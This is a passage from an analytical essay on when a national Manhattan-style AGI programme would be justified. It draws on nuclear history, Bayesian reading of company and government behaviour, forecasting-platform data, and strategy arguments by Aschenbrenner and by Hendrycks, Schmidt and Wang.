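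Companies may have good reasons for not investing in something, though. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to back large energy projects that industry considered too uncertain. Stine reports that it ended in 1986, after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. An AI fund would need a way to tell valuable but unprofitable research from unpromising research.

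### What a programme could lose

Competing companies can tell from each other's models whether they are falling behind, but a single national project would have no domestic rival to compare itself with. The Human Genome Project finished early partly because a private competitor appeared, and none could have appeared if the project had absorbed every leading laboratory.

Pooling also reduces the number of ideas researchers try at full scale. A single run on all the available chips depends on one training method, and in reinforcement learning, at least, the method can limit performance however large the budget. The programme could split its computing among five internal teams, but each would then have about as much as a separate laboratory had before, losing most of the gain in scale.

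Some private investment would probably disappear too. Shareholders won't willingly pay for data centres they expect the government to take over. If a $122 billion programme led the four companies to cut their plans by a sixth, total spending would not rise. Levin and Maas also warn that a government racing for AGI might change its rules on immigration, intellectual property and exports in ways that disrupt research elsewhere.

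The government would also have to buy quickly. The Manhattan Project did so under unusual conditions. According to Stine, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the work gave it essentially a blank cheque. A modern programme would probably face competitive tenders, lawsuits from the companies it took chips from, and public hearings. Pooling the leading laboratories' computing would gain about a year, so taking a year to settle the contracts would cancel the whole benefit.

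## What the conduct of companies and governments reveals

In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a 29-year-old physicist serving as a lieutenant in a Soviet air squadron, wrote to Stalin urging him to restart nuclear research. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In the army he looked in his spare time for new papers on uranium, and noticed that foreign journals, which had published them regularly before the war, had stopped. He concluded that physicists abroad were still studying fission, but in secret, and were therefore working on a bomb.

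The story has good support. A biographical entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, which uses another spelling of his name, describes his letters in 1941 and 1942 to Stalin, other officials and Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. A 1995 New York Review of Books review of historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* gives much the same account and adds that Flyorov was right. The exact wording of the letters is less certain because distorted versions have appeared in print.

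The silence meant something because physicists normally published their work, and now they had stopped publishing on one subject. According to a 1976 article in Physics Today, British scientists found the idea of scientific secrecy entirely alien when Leo Szilard first worried about a chain reaction in the 1930s.

But the silence did not show that a bomb was within reach. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of the papers to the end of 1940. That date may be unreliable, because the paper also puts the start of the Manhattan Project about two years too early. If it is roughly right about the journals, the papers disappeared almost a year before Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to move as fast as possible on research. When the papers disappeared, physicists feared that a bomb might be possible but did not know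 how to make one. By the time Flyorov wrote to Stalin, the American effort had grown to match what he had inferred.

His letters may not have mattered much either, although Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science at the State Defence Committee, later recalled them as an essential reason for the Soviet decision. The New York Review of Books treats this as less certain, because Soviet spies had also obtained the British MAUD report, which stated outright that a bomb was feasible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. Kurchatov's laboratory still had only about 100 staff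 in 1944, and Stalin did not begin a crash programme until after Hiroshima.

### From missing papers to AI laboratories

Levin and Maas's sixth criterion applies the same kind of inference to AI. Companies guard their research and governments classify theirs, but both have to make some choices in public. If scientists at a leading laboratory admit that they wouldn't know how to spend a much larger budget, the field is probably not ready. A laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts far more money may have found a way to use it. Levin and Maas would also watch for governments that abruptly adopt more nationalistic AI policies or put opaque funding into private firms. When actors with inside information and a record of good judgement change their behaviour, Levin and Maas think outsiders should ask what those actors know that others don't.

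How much an outsider should learn from such a change depends on how often it would happen anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this exact:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(signal if true) / P(signal if false)

Suppose, using invented numbers for Flyorov's case, that journals would stop printing uranium papers with 90% probability if a secret bomb project existed and 10% if it did not. Their silence would then be nine times as likely if there was a project. Someone who began with a 10% belief in a secret project, or odds of 1 to 9, should raise it to 50% after noticing the silence.

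AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods private, so their secrecy is only weak evidence that they know how to reach AGI. If they would withhold their best results with 90% probability when they knew how to reach AGI and 75% when they were only protecting a product, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Seeing them withhold results would then raise a 10% belief that they know how to reach AGI to about 12%.

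Most of the changes an outsider could watch for in AI have a second explanation of this kind:

| Visible change | What it could reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory raises far more money | Its researchers know how to turn money into progress | Its products sell well, or investors fear missing out |
| It stops publishing one line of research | The results bring AGI closer | The results would help competitors |
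| Senior scientists move to the same place or drop out of public view | A serious new project has begun | Better pay, or a quarrel with the old employer |
| It buys much more computing than its customers use | It expects very large experiments to succeed | It is betting on future demand |
| It tightens security around its models | It has something worth stealing | A recent incident, or pressure from officials |
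| A government signs contracts and won't disclose their purpose | A state programme has started | Ordinary military or intelligence work |

These signals are hard to interpret, even for people with inside access. METR's researchers saw the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment, and were still very unsure what it meant. OpenAI's security restrictions on Astra suggest that the company thought the model could do damage, but a model can be dangerous without bringing AGI closer.

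Several changes at once would be more informative than one. If a company stopped publishing on continual learning, hired most of the field's specialists and reserved a large data centre, all within a few months and without a product to sell, commercial caution would be a poor explanation. An observer would need to know what was normal beforehand. Flyorov could recognise that fission papers had disappeared only because he had been reading the journals when they still published them.

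### The signs of 2020, read again

Levin and Maas applied the criterion themselves in 2020, and their results are a good test of it. They regarded the behaviour of the relevant actors as "a fairly strong signal" that the field had not reached the runway, based on three observations.

By 2020, no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. The largest deal Levin and Maas mention is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, spread over several years. Yet Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each had research budgets above $10 billion a year, so a laboratory with a convincing case for AGI should have been able to find a backer. Levin and Maas estimate that the computing for GPT-3, the most startling model of 2020, cost about $12 million.

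OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly 4,000 times the estimated cost of training GPT-3, though the $50 billion also pays for experiments and serving customers.

They also observed that hardly any leading laboratory or researcher claimed to have a full engineering roadmap to AGI. Even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that existing methods could be scaled up to AGI. This has partly reversed. OpenAI has set a target date for an automated researcher, Khoja and Hiscott think the remaining work is mostly ordinary research and engineering, and the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has announced that AGI is here. None of them has published a list of problems that the field accepts as complete.

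Finally, they observed that no state appeared to have begun a sprint. They thought a secret American or Chinese project would at least have caused persistent rumours, because AI researchers worked so openly across borders. There is still no public evidence of a sprint, but this absence is weaker evidence than it was, because leading laboratories have become more secretive and a hidden project would stand out less.

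So the fact that Levin and Maas could quantify has reversed, but that does not simply reverse their conclusion. If the absence of money counted against readiness, its presence must count in favour, though not necessarily as strongly. Suppose that in 2020 there was a 90% chance that investors would spend heavily if AGI was within reach of a sprint, and a 30% chance if it was not. Someone who started at even odds that AGI was within reach should have dropped to about 13% after seeing no heavy spending, whereas heavy spending would have raised the figure to 75%.

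By 2026 AI companies had products that earned tens of billions of dollars, so investors had a reason to spend whether or not AGI was close. If that raises the chance of heavy spending when AGI is not close from 30% to 75%, the same spending should raise an observer's estimate that AGI is close from 50% to only 55%. These figures are again invented, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that heavy spending has become weaker evidence. It now mainly shows that people will pay for coding assistants and chatbots, although the earlier lack of funding was good evidence that nobody had a convincing plan for AGI.

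Companies that have seen the results of their own experiments keep buying chips, some while spending more cash than they take in, so they evidently expect more computing to produce models that customers want. This supports the criteria about the production function and capital intensiveness more than it supports the claim that few ideas are missing.

The absence of a government sprint to build AGI has also become harder to interpret. In 2020, a government that believed AGI was within reach would have had to pay for the sprint itself. In 2026, it might leave the work to companies that are already spending on that scale. Its inaction could mean that officials think the field isn't ready, or that they think it is ready but public money would add little.

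### The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project

The clearest official call for a national programme came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this was the first of 32 recommendations. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary written the same week, says the news lit up every AI policy researcher's phone.

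Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission's proposal stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategies. Critics said it offered little evidence and pointed out that its recommendations did not cover AI safety or evaluation. In Levin and Maas's terms, the commission did not list sub-problems or estimate what a given budget would buy.

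The US-China commission's call for a race to AGI is better evidence of rivalry with China than of readiness. Congress created the commission to study how relations with China affect national security, so its members have reason to look for contests that America might lose. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which presented an interview with commission members Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, placed the call in the context of a bipartisan desire to outcompete China. The commission also has less to lose than a company if it wrongly thinks AGI is near. A company can lose billions, while the commission has no programme budget at risk and can leave Congress to fund the project it recommends.

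The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* for 2025 include ten key items, and the public part of that list does not repeat the call made a year earlier. On AI, the commission wanted the government to track exported chips and to let users in countries of concern rent advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. It used the language of a national goal only for other technologies, asking for "Quantum First" by 2030 and a stronger biotechnology industry before the end of the decade.

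One of the ten items, from a chapter on China's manufacturing and innovation, is classified, and the public text shows only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. The AGI programme may have moved into the secret annex, as someone who reasons like Flyorov might suspect, but the item could as easily concern chips, quantum computers or factories. Even if it did concern AGI, it would only be a recommendation to Congress and would not prove that anyone had started work.

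The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* appeared on 18 November 2026. Its AI chapter covers China's attempt to control the technology "from Wafer to Weights", meaning from chips to finished models. None of the ten chapter titles mentions AGI or a Manhattan Project, although chapter titles are a poor guide to recommendations. A renewed call for such a project would add little evidence of readiness unless the commission also explained what had changed in the science since 2024.

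### Genesis and the Super Intelligence Force

The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025, funds the use of AI in scientific research. It shows that officials expect existing and forthcoming models to be useful to scientists, which is compatible with any view about AGI. The roughly $5 billion committed to it is about a tenth of OpenAI's expected spending on computing in 2026. That would be a strangely small start if officials had secretly concluded that a state sprint to AGI would succeed. The official comparison with the Manhattan Project looks mostly like publicity.

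The Super Intelligence Force, created in October 2026, coordinates strategy, has 120 days to report on risks and standards, and has a meeting with companies in December. Despite its name, this work does not suggest a crash programme, and a government usually commissions a study because it hasn't made up its mind. The Force does show that the White House now takes very capable AI seriously enough to create a separate body for it. Levin and Maas saw little sign of such concern in 2020. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September is another sign of it, but the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors and would not give the government a model or any computing power.

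The Force's report could reveal more than the creation of the Force itself. A proposal for more safety testing would suggest that officials expect companies to keep leading development. A request for authority to reserve chips, power and staff for a single project would be much closer to the change in behaviour that Levin and Maas describe, particularly if the Force published its technical reasons.

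### China and Europe

Levin and Maas cited the Chinese State Council's 2017 AI plan as evidence of long-term strategic interest, but thought that Chinese and American policy both focused mainly on AI below human level. The plan's best-known aim was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council followed it with the "AI Plus" initiative, which set targets for spreading AI, including AI devices and agents, through the economy. Like the Genesis Mission, this is a programme for applying AI. China's drive to make its own chips would help a sprint to AGI, but American export controls are reason enough for that drive.

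Nobody can rule out a secret Chinese programme, and officials may treat the lack of evidence as a sign of one. The commission reasoned similarly about quantum computing in 2025, when it presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking machines and was probably hiding its most advanced work. This assumption may be prudent for defence planning, but it doesn't help officials find out what China is doing, because published results would count as progress and missing results as concealment. Flyorov had seen a change, so an official who wants to reason as he did would need to show that particular Chinese researchers or laboratories used to publish on a subject and have stopped.

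The European Union's main recent commitment is InvestAI, which the European Commission announced in February 2025. It aimed to mobilise €200 billion of public and private money, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI models. European leaders' worry about depending on American and Chinese technology is enough to explain the plan. The gigafactory fund is only about a tenth of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, so it looks more like an attempt to keep competing than a bet that Europe could win.

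### Herding, profit and bluff

When five companies buy chips, their judgements are probably only partly independent. Each company sees the results of its own experiments, but its directors also know what competitors are spending and what happens to firms that fall behind. If all five judgements were independent and each had the modest ratio of 1.2 used above, together they would multiply the odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and raise a 50% belief to 71%. If one company had made a judgement and the other four had copied it, the belief should rise only to 55%. The right figure is probably between the two. Government concern may not be independent evidence either, because governments can cite company spending as proof that AGI is near, and companies can then cite that concern to their investors.

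Soviet officials avoided part of this problem in 1942, perhaps only because they were so secretive. The New York Review of Books notes that they consulted several scientists about the bomb without telling them what Soviet spies had found. This made the scientists' opinions a separate check on the intelligence. A government today could ask researchers for their views before showing them what their competitors believe, and give more weight to people whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

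Commercial interest distorts what companies do as well as what they claim. A firm that expects AGI in thirty years can still profit from buying chips now if each new model sells. Appearing confident also helps it attract investors and staff. Spending is stronger evidence than a press release because a company loses money if it is wrong, but part of that loss falls on lenders and shareholders who may know less than the managers do.

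Beria's worry about planted information applies here too. A company could announce an enormous data centre to discourage competitors, then build half of it. A state could exaggerate its programme to impress a rival, or describe it as ordinary research to avoid alarming one. Observers can check some of these claims against power connections, chip deliveries and construction work, which are harder to fake than budgets.

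Choices that go against a company's immediate interest deserve more attention. For example, a laboratory might turn down profitable customers to keep its chips for research, which would be especially telling if it did so for a year or more. xAI did the opposite when it agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A company convinced that those chips would get it to AGI first would probably have kept them, although xAI may have preferred its newer ones. Anthropic can evidently use far more computing than it owns, but the deal doesn't show whether it wants the chips for research or for its customers.

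## Why the moment of readiness is hard to forecast

Few people try to forecast when the field will be ready for a national programme, which is what a government planning one needs to know. Thousands of people have instead forecast when AGI will arrive, and an official who can't tell how near it is from companies' conduct can consult those forecasts. Others forecast when a government will launch a programme, but that may happen whether or not the field is ready.

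Two people who both expect AGI in 2035 can disagree about when the field will be ready for a national programme. One might think researchers already know what to build and lack only chips, in which case the field is ready today and a programme begun now could finish by 2030. The other might expect somebody to find a missing idea in 2034, after which companies would need only a year to build AGI. In that case, there may never be a time when a programme would help much.

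The dates also depend on one another. Someone who expects a crash programme in 2028 will probably expect AGI sooner because of it, so an official who treated that early AGI date as a sign of readiness would be reasoning in a circle. Launch dates are also a poor guide to readiness, since DARPA launched Strategic Computing in 1983, when the field was far from ready.

### What nuclear physicists expected

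People who distrust expert forecasts often cite the nuclear physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi, but both men's forecasts look better when one checks what they said and when.

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of atomic power were "moonshine". Reports of the remark differ. In *Nature*'s account, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he dismisses anyone who looks to transmutation as a source of power. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) told New Zealanders that experiments had disproved the theory. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, quotes a more careful version, in which he limits his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".

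Rutherford was right, with that qualification. Physicists could split lithium nuclei with protons, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. With million-volt protons, they would have used about six million times as much energy as they got back.

He did not always qualify his doubts. A biography gives another version of the remarks, in which he wrongly thought scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent. Yet around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities, if someone could produce them cheaply in quantity. That same month, less than three years before the discovery of fission, Niels Bohr thought that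 useful atomic energy looked more remote the more physicists learned.

Leo Szilard had the right mechanism in 1933 but still couldn't say when it would work. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls first suspecting beryllium, because an incorrect published value for the mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. He wanted £2,000 to test the elements one by one, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise it and failed. At that stage the field could have used a few thousand pounds and someone willing to do dull work, but it had no use for a national programme.

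On 21 December 1938, Szilard asked the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent on the chain reaction, to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. In Berlin that month, Hahn and Strassmann found the evidence for fission. Szilard cancelled his request by telegram on 26 January 1939.

A few days later Szilard urged Fermi to keep the subject secret. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

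The only source for this conversation is Szilard, who recorded it about two decades later. If he remembered correctly, Fermi gave his estimate before anyone had made the crucial measurement. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon, and Fermi confirmed them with a different experiment. By June Fermi and Szilard were too optimistic. They believed that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until the visiting physicist George Placzek explained why this wouldn't work. Fermi's 10% estimate was not necessarily a bad forecast, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

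### Why no agreed alarm may sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, used this history in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that people will not agree AGI is close until it is nearly here, and perhaps not even then. He was replying to people who wanted to put off safety research until AGI was nearer.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968. They put students in a room to fill out a questionnaire, then let in smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door,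 but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He thinks AGI will produce plenty of smoke and no alarm, for several reasons:

- **The last few years look like the earlier ones.** Experts who don't see how to build something tend to say it is fifty years away, whether the true figure is fifty or two. Wilbur Wright said this about powered flight in 1901, two years before he and his brother flew.
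- **The best-informed people set the date.** A breakthrough comes when the leading group knows enough, while most experts judge from their own, more ordinary knowledge.
- **Tools improve.** Researchers judge the difficulty of AGI by how hard their work is now, although a student may soon be able to do in a week what takes them months.
- **Impressive results are ambiguous.** The first hard-looking tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

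Yudkowsky slightly distorts the nuclear evidence. He describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission in 1933, before anyone had discovered fission. He also presents Fermi's estimate of a 10% chance of success as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible.

His main prediction has held up well so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. AI has since achieved them, but people still did not agree that AGI was near. When the head of Nvidia declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus disputed it within hours.

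Yudkowsky was less successful at predicting how people would behave. He expected researchers to be embarrassed to say that AGI might be ten years away until the signs were blatant. People now say this routinely, and the White House has a "Super Intelligence Force". The fear of looking foolish has faded even though experts still disagree about the date. But he allowed for such a change shortly before AGI arrives, so nobody can judge this part of his argument until then.

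Governments can also act without an agreed sign that the research is ready. In 2024 the US-China commission called for a crash programme largely because it wanted to beat China. For a national programme, then, acting on a false sign of readiness may be a greater danger than missing a real one.

Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. In November 1941 Compton's committee expected atomic bombs within three or four years of an all-out effort, and in 1961 Low's group at NASA expected a Moon landing between 1968 and 1971. Both groups were right, and both already knew fairly well what work remained, whereas Wright in 1901 and Fermi in January 1939 did not. Two successes prove little, but they suggest that forecasts improve at about the time a field becomes ready. A government could therefore use forecasts to plan a project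 it already understands, but not to find out years ahead when it will understand one.

Yudkowsky also describes a useful way to test forecasters. At a conference, several well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered rather tentatively. One thought no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other thought AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50% to 60%, and a few months later it had risen to as much as 70%.

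To judge readiness, a government could ask researchers what would remain unsolved after two years even with ten times the budget. A researcher who can't answer probably has no clear idea what the money would achieve.

### A runway that may never appear

An observer would have different chances of recognising each of the three situations that Levin and Maas describe.

If AI research is not yet ready for a large national programme, researchers may have missed some basic operations that human thought depends on, or misunderstood an essential part of intelligence. Once someone discovers what they missed or misunderstood, there will be a list of engineering problems that a government can see.

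If the field was **on the runway already** in 2020, making GPT-3 much larger would have been enough. Levin and Maas allowed that this might succeed with GPT-5 or only with GPT-12, and GPT-5 has since been released without settling the matter. A successful programme would confirm that the field was on the runway, but a failed model does little to rule it out, because a believer can always wait for a larger one.

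In the **no runway** scenario, one cheap discovery in mathematics, neuroscience or computer science completes the work. Levin and Maas say nobody could know in advance that we were in this scenario, and the only proof would be the sudden appearance of AGI.

The reason is that an approaching runway and a missing one look the same beforehand. In both cases models improve, researchers disagree about what is missing, and nobody has a complete list of problems. Some invented numbers show how little an observer might learn by waiting. Suppose an official gives an 80% chance that the field is approaching a runway and 20% that none exists. If a runway exists, it has a 10% chance of appearing each year. If none exists, the final discovery also has a 10% chance each year. After ten years with neither event, both possibilities have survived equally well:

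0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 in each case

The official should still put the chance of an approaching runway at 80%. If the final discovery had only a 2% chance each year, a decade of waiting would lower that to 63%. But the official has no good way to estimate either rate.

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay explains why even a perfect forecaster would give no warning of such a discovery. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if the last discovery has a steady 5% chance each year, a good forecaster will keep expecting it in 20 years until the year it happens.

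Real discoveries are less random than dice, because researchers learn from failure. But what Szilard had learned by December 1938 persuaded him to stop pursuing a chain reaction. The discovery of fission was cheap and sudden, but a huge engineering project had to follow it. A final discovery in AI would not need such a project if the machines were already running.

### Current forecasts and what they count

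The wording of a question can greatly change AI researchers' forecasts. The research group AI Impacts published the details of a survey of 352 people who had presented work at two leading AI conferences in 2015. Those asked when machines could perform every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 44 years. Those asked the same about every occupation gave a 50% chance within 121 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two forecasts should have been close.

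Yudkowsky thinks the researchers had no means of making the estimate they gave. Commenters on his essay suggest that the order of the questions may explain the answer instead. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for four particular jobs, then for a job they expected to be automated especially late. They had put each one later than the last, so they may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still. Either way, a government shouldn't base a timetable on the answer.

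The forecasting platform Metaculus combines the predictions of people who choose to take part and can revise their answers. It has separate questions on "weakly general" AI, for which the standard is lower, and on the first general AI. In July 2020 Anthony (2020), a user of the site, added a question about programmes, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*

| Event | Date of forecast | Median date | Forecasters |
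|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | About 1,800 |
| Weakly general AI | 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | About 1,800 |
| First general AI | 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | About 1,900 |
| First general AI | 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | About 1,900 |
| Manhattan or Apollo project launched | 30 December 2024 | 19 May 2028 | 71 |
| Manhattan or Apollo project launched | 30 October 2025 | 22 November 2027 | 89 |
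| Manhattan or Apollo project launched | 26 October 2026 | 19 February 2028 | 91 |

Between July and October 2026, the median forecast date for general AI moved almost two years earlier, and the median for weakly general AI moved almost one year earlier. Over the year to October 2026, the median for a state programme moved about three months later. Perhaps forecasters think faster private progress doesn't make a state programme more likely. But only two people had started forecasting on that question in the past year, so many of its forecasts may be old.

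The range of answers supports the second explanation. On 26 October, forecasters put a 25% chance on a launch before 10 July 2026, although that date had passed and the question was still open. At the end of 2024, forecasters had put a 25% chance on a launch before October 2025. That earlier forecast was not necessarily wrong, because an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen. The later one is harder to defend, unless some forecasters believe a programme has already begun in secret or that an existing effort will count.

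Whether an existing effort counts depends on the definition. The title of the Metaculus question sets no minimum budget and doesn't specify whether a government must be in charge. Berg and Ho require both a government initiative and spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $122 billion a year. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, a small play-money market, requires a single project that costs at least $10 billion and pursues any goal related to AI. Nationalising a large laboratory also counts. At one point the market's traders gave a 42% chance by 2027 and 77% by 2030. A government could meet Manifold's criteria with a twelfth of the annual sum that Berg and Ho require, and without trying to build AGI.

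Forecasters are much more doubtful that a government will build the first AGI. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that it would come from a government project at 10%. Two years later they put it at 11%, even though the US-China commission had called for a programme and the White House had launched the Genesis Mission in between. Forecasters therefore typically expect a programme to launch almost three years before AGI, but still think companies will probably build it. This could mean they expect a late launch, or that they expect a government to fund companies without absorbing them.

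The workshop run by Anderson-Samways and Delaney estimated a 34% chance of a government-led project, but this estimate was for a system that speeds up AI research tenfold and assumed that the system appears in the United States by 2035. The two percentages are answers to different questions, so neither can be used to correct the other.

*Will the US government control the first AGI* looks at how often the US government controlled major innovations in the past, which gives a rough starting point for such estimates. Its author warns that this rate ignores everything particular to AI and to today's government, and asks whether such control has become less common since the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

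An official who combines forecasts can also end up with a schedule in which superintelligence arrives before general AI. On Metaculus, the median forecast from 357 people was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. This can happen even if every forecaster is consistent, because different people answered each question and adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total.

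### Why experience teaches forecasters so little

Someone who forecasts readiness may never find out whether they were right, whereas weather forecasters find out every day and improve as a result. If nobody launches a programme, the field might have been ready for years without anyone knowing. If a programme fails, poor management may be to blame, as it partly was with Strategic Computing. Even success is ambiguous when companies might have reached the goal just as soon without the programme. So nobody has a good record of forecasting readiness, and an official can't choose an adviser on that basis.

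Officials could ask researchers to predict smaller events whose outcomes can be checked, such as whether a named problem will be solved within two years. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed asking researchers what they were confident would not happen within a set time, then checking their answers later. Another suggested asking how much warning each proposed alarm would give. The answers would show which researchers understand the pace of the field, though someone who predicts test scores well may still be wrong about what AGI requires.

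Even good forecasters are late when important results are kept secret. In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi knew that fission released neutrons, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers while they argued about publishing. Szilard wanted to hold the results back even after Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had published the same finding. If every group had kept silent, outsiders in April would have been debating whether fission released neutrons while physicists in the laboratories were working out how to use the neutrons. If an AI company solved continual learning and kept it secret, public forecasts could be out of date too, and the company's own staff might not know what a rival had solved.

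Large numbers of forecasters don't make up for this, because they read the same papers, test the same released models and often look at one another's predictions. When their errors are related, a simple formula gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Nobody has measured ρ for readiness. Even if it were as low as 0.1, the 91 people who forecast a programme would be equivalent to about nine independent forecasters, and the 1,900 who forecast general AI to about ten, which is the limit however many more joined. One researcher who had seen unpublished results could add more information than another thousand people who had not.

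## Conditions beyond technical readiness

Even if a government had seen the unpublished results and knew the field was ready, it would still need a purpose for the programme that private companies could not serve, a way to control the resulting system, protection against theft, legal authority and suitable partners. Writers on strategy disagree about all of these. Most are writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and several of their arguments are weaker if the goal is only AGI.

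### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would be so powerful that a lead of a few months could decide a war.
2. A start-up can't protect it from a determined foreign intelligence service.
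3. Company heads have no legitimate claim to command such a weapon, and competition tempts them to neglect safety.
4. Only a government can provide the security, the chain of command and the coordination between companies.

Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will therefore take charge by 2027 or 2028. He expects laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, with contracts like those Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Defense Department, rather than be literally nationalised. He says his main claim is descriptive, that such a project is coming whether or not it turns out well. He adds that if the project is inevitable, an early start is better, because securing the laboratories and organising the work would take a couple of years.

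Very little of his argument concerns speed. By his reasoning, a project could be worthwhile even if it brought superintelligence no closer, because its purpose would be to secure and control the technology. For the same reason, technical readiness alone would not be enough to justify such a project.

The argument depends on the fourth step. Theft and illegitimate command are good reasons for a government to guard laboratories and restrict what they do, but they don't show that it has to merge them. Boeing and Lockheed Martin both build military aircraft under government security, and they remain separate companies. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation would be too slow once AI began improving itself so quickly that the situation changed every week. That worry is reasonable if such an "intelligence explosion" happens, but the best estimate so far, by Cunningham and colleagues, is that the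 feedback between better AI and faster research can't yet sustain itself. His case for starting early is weaker still, because it assumes that the project is inevitable.

Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described him, in the month the essay came out, as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. The firm, Situational Awareness LP, shares the essay's name. His financial interest is a good reason to look for independent support for his dates, though it doesn't make his premises false.

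### Whether rivals would let it finish

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence could be decisive but conclude that a national project to build it would be a mistake. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since taken charge of AI models at Meta. They argue that a country that controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that losing control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case.

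Rivals would also have the opportunity to sabotage the programme. Satellites would easily spot a huge computing centre in the desert, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. A hostile state could recruit insiders, corrupt the training data, attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data centre to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say it already exists.

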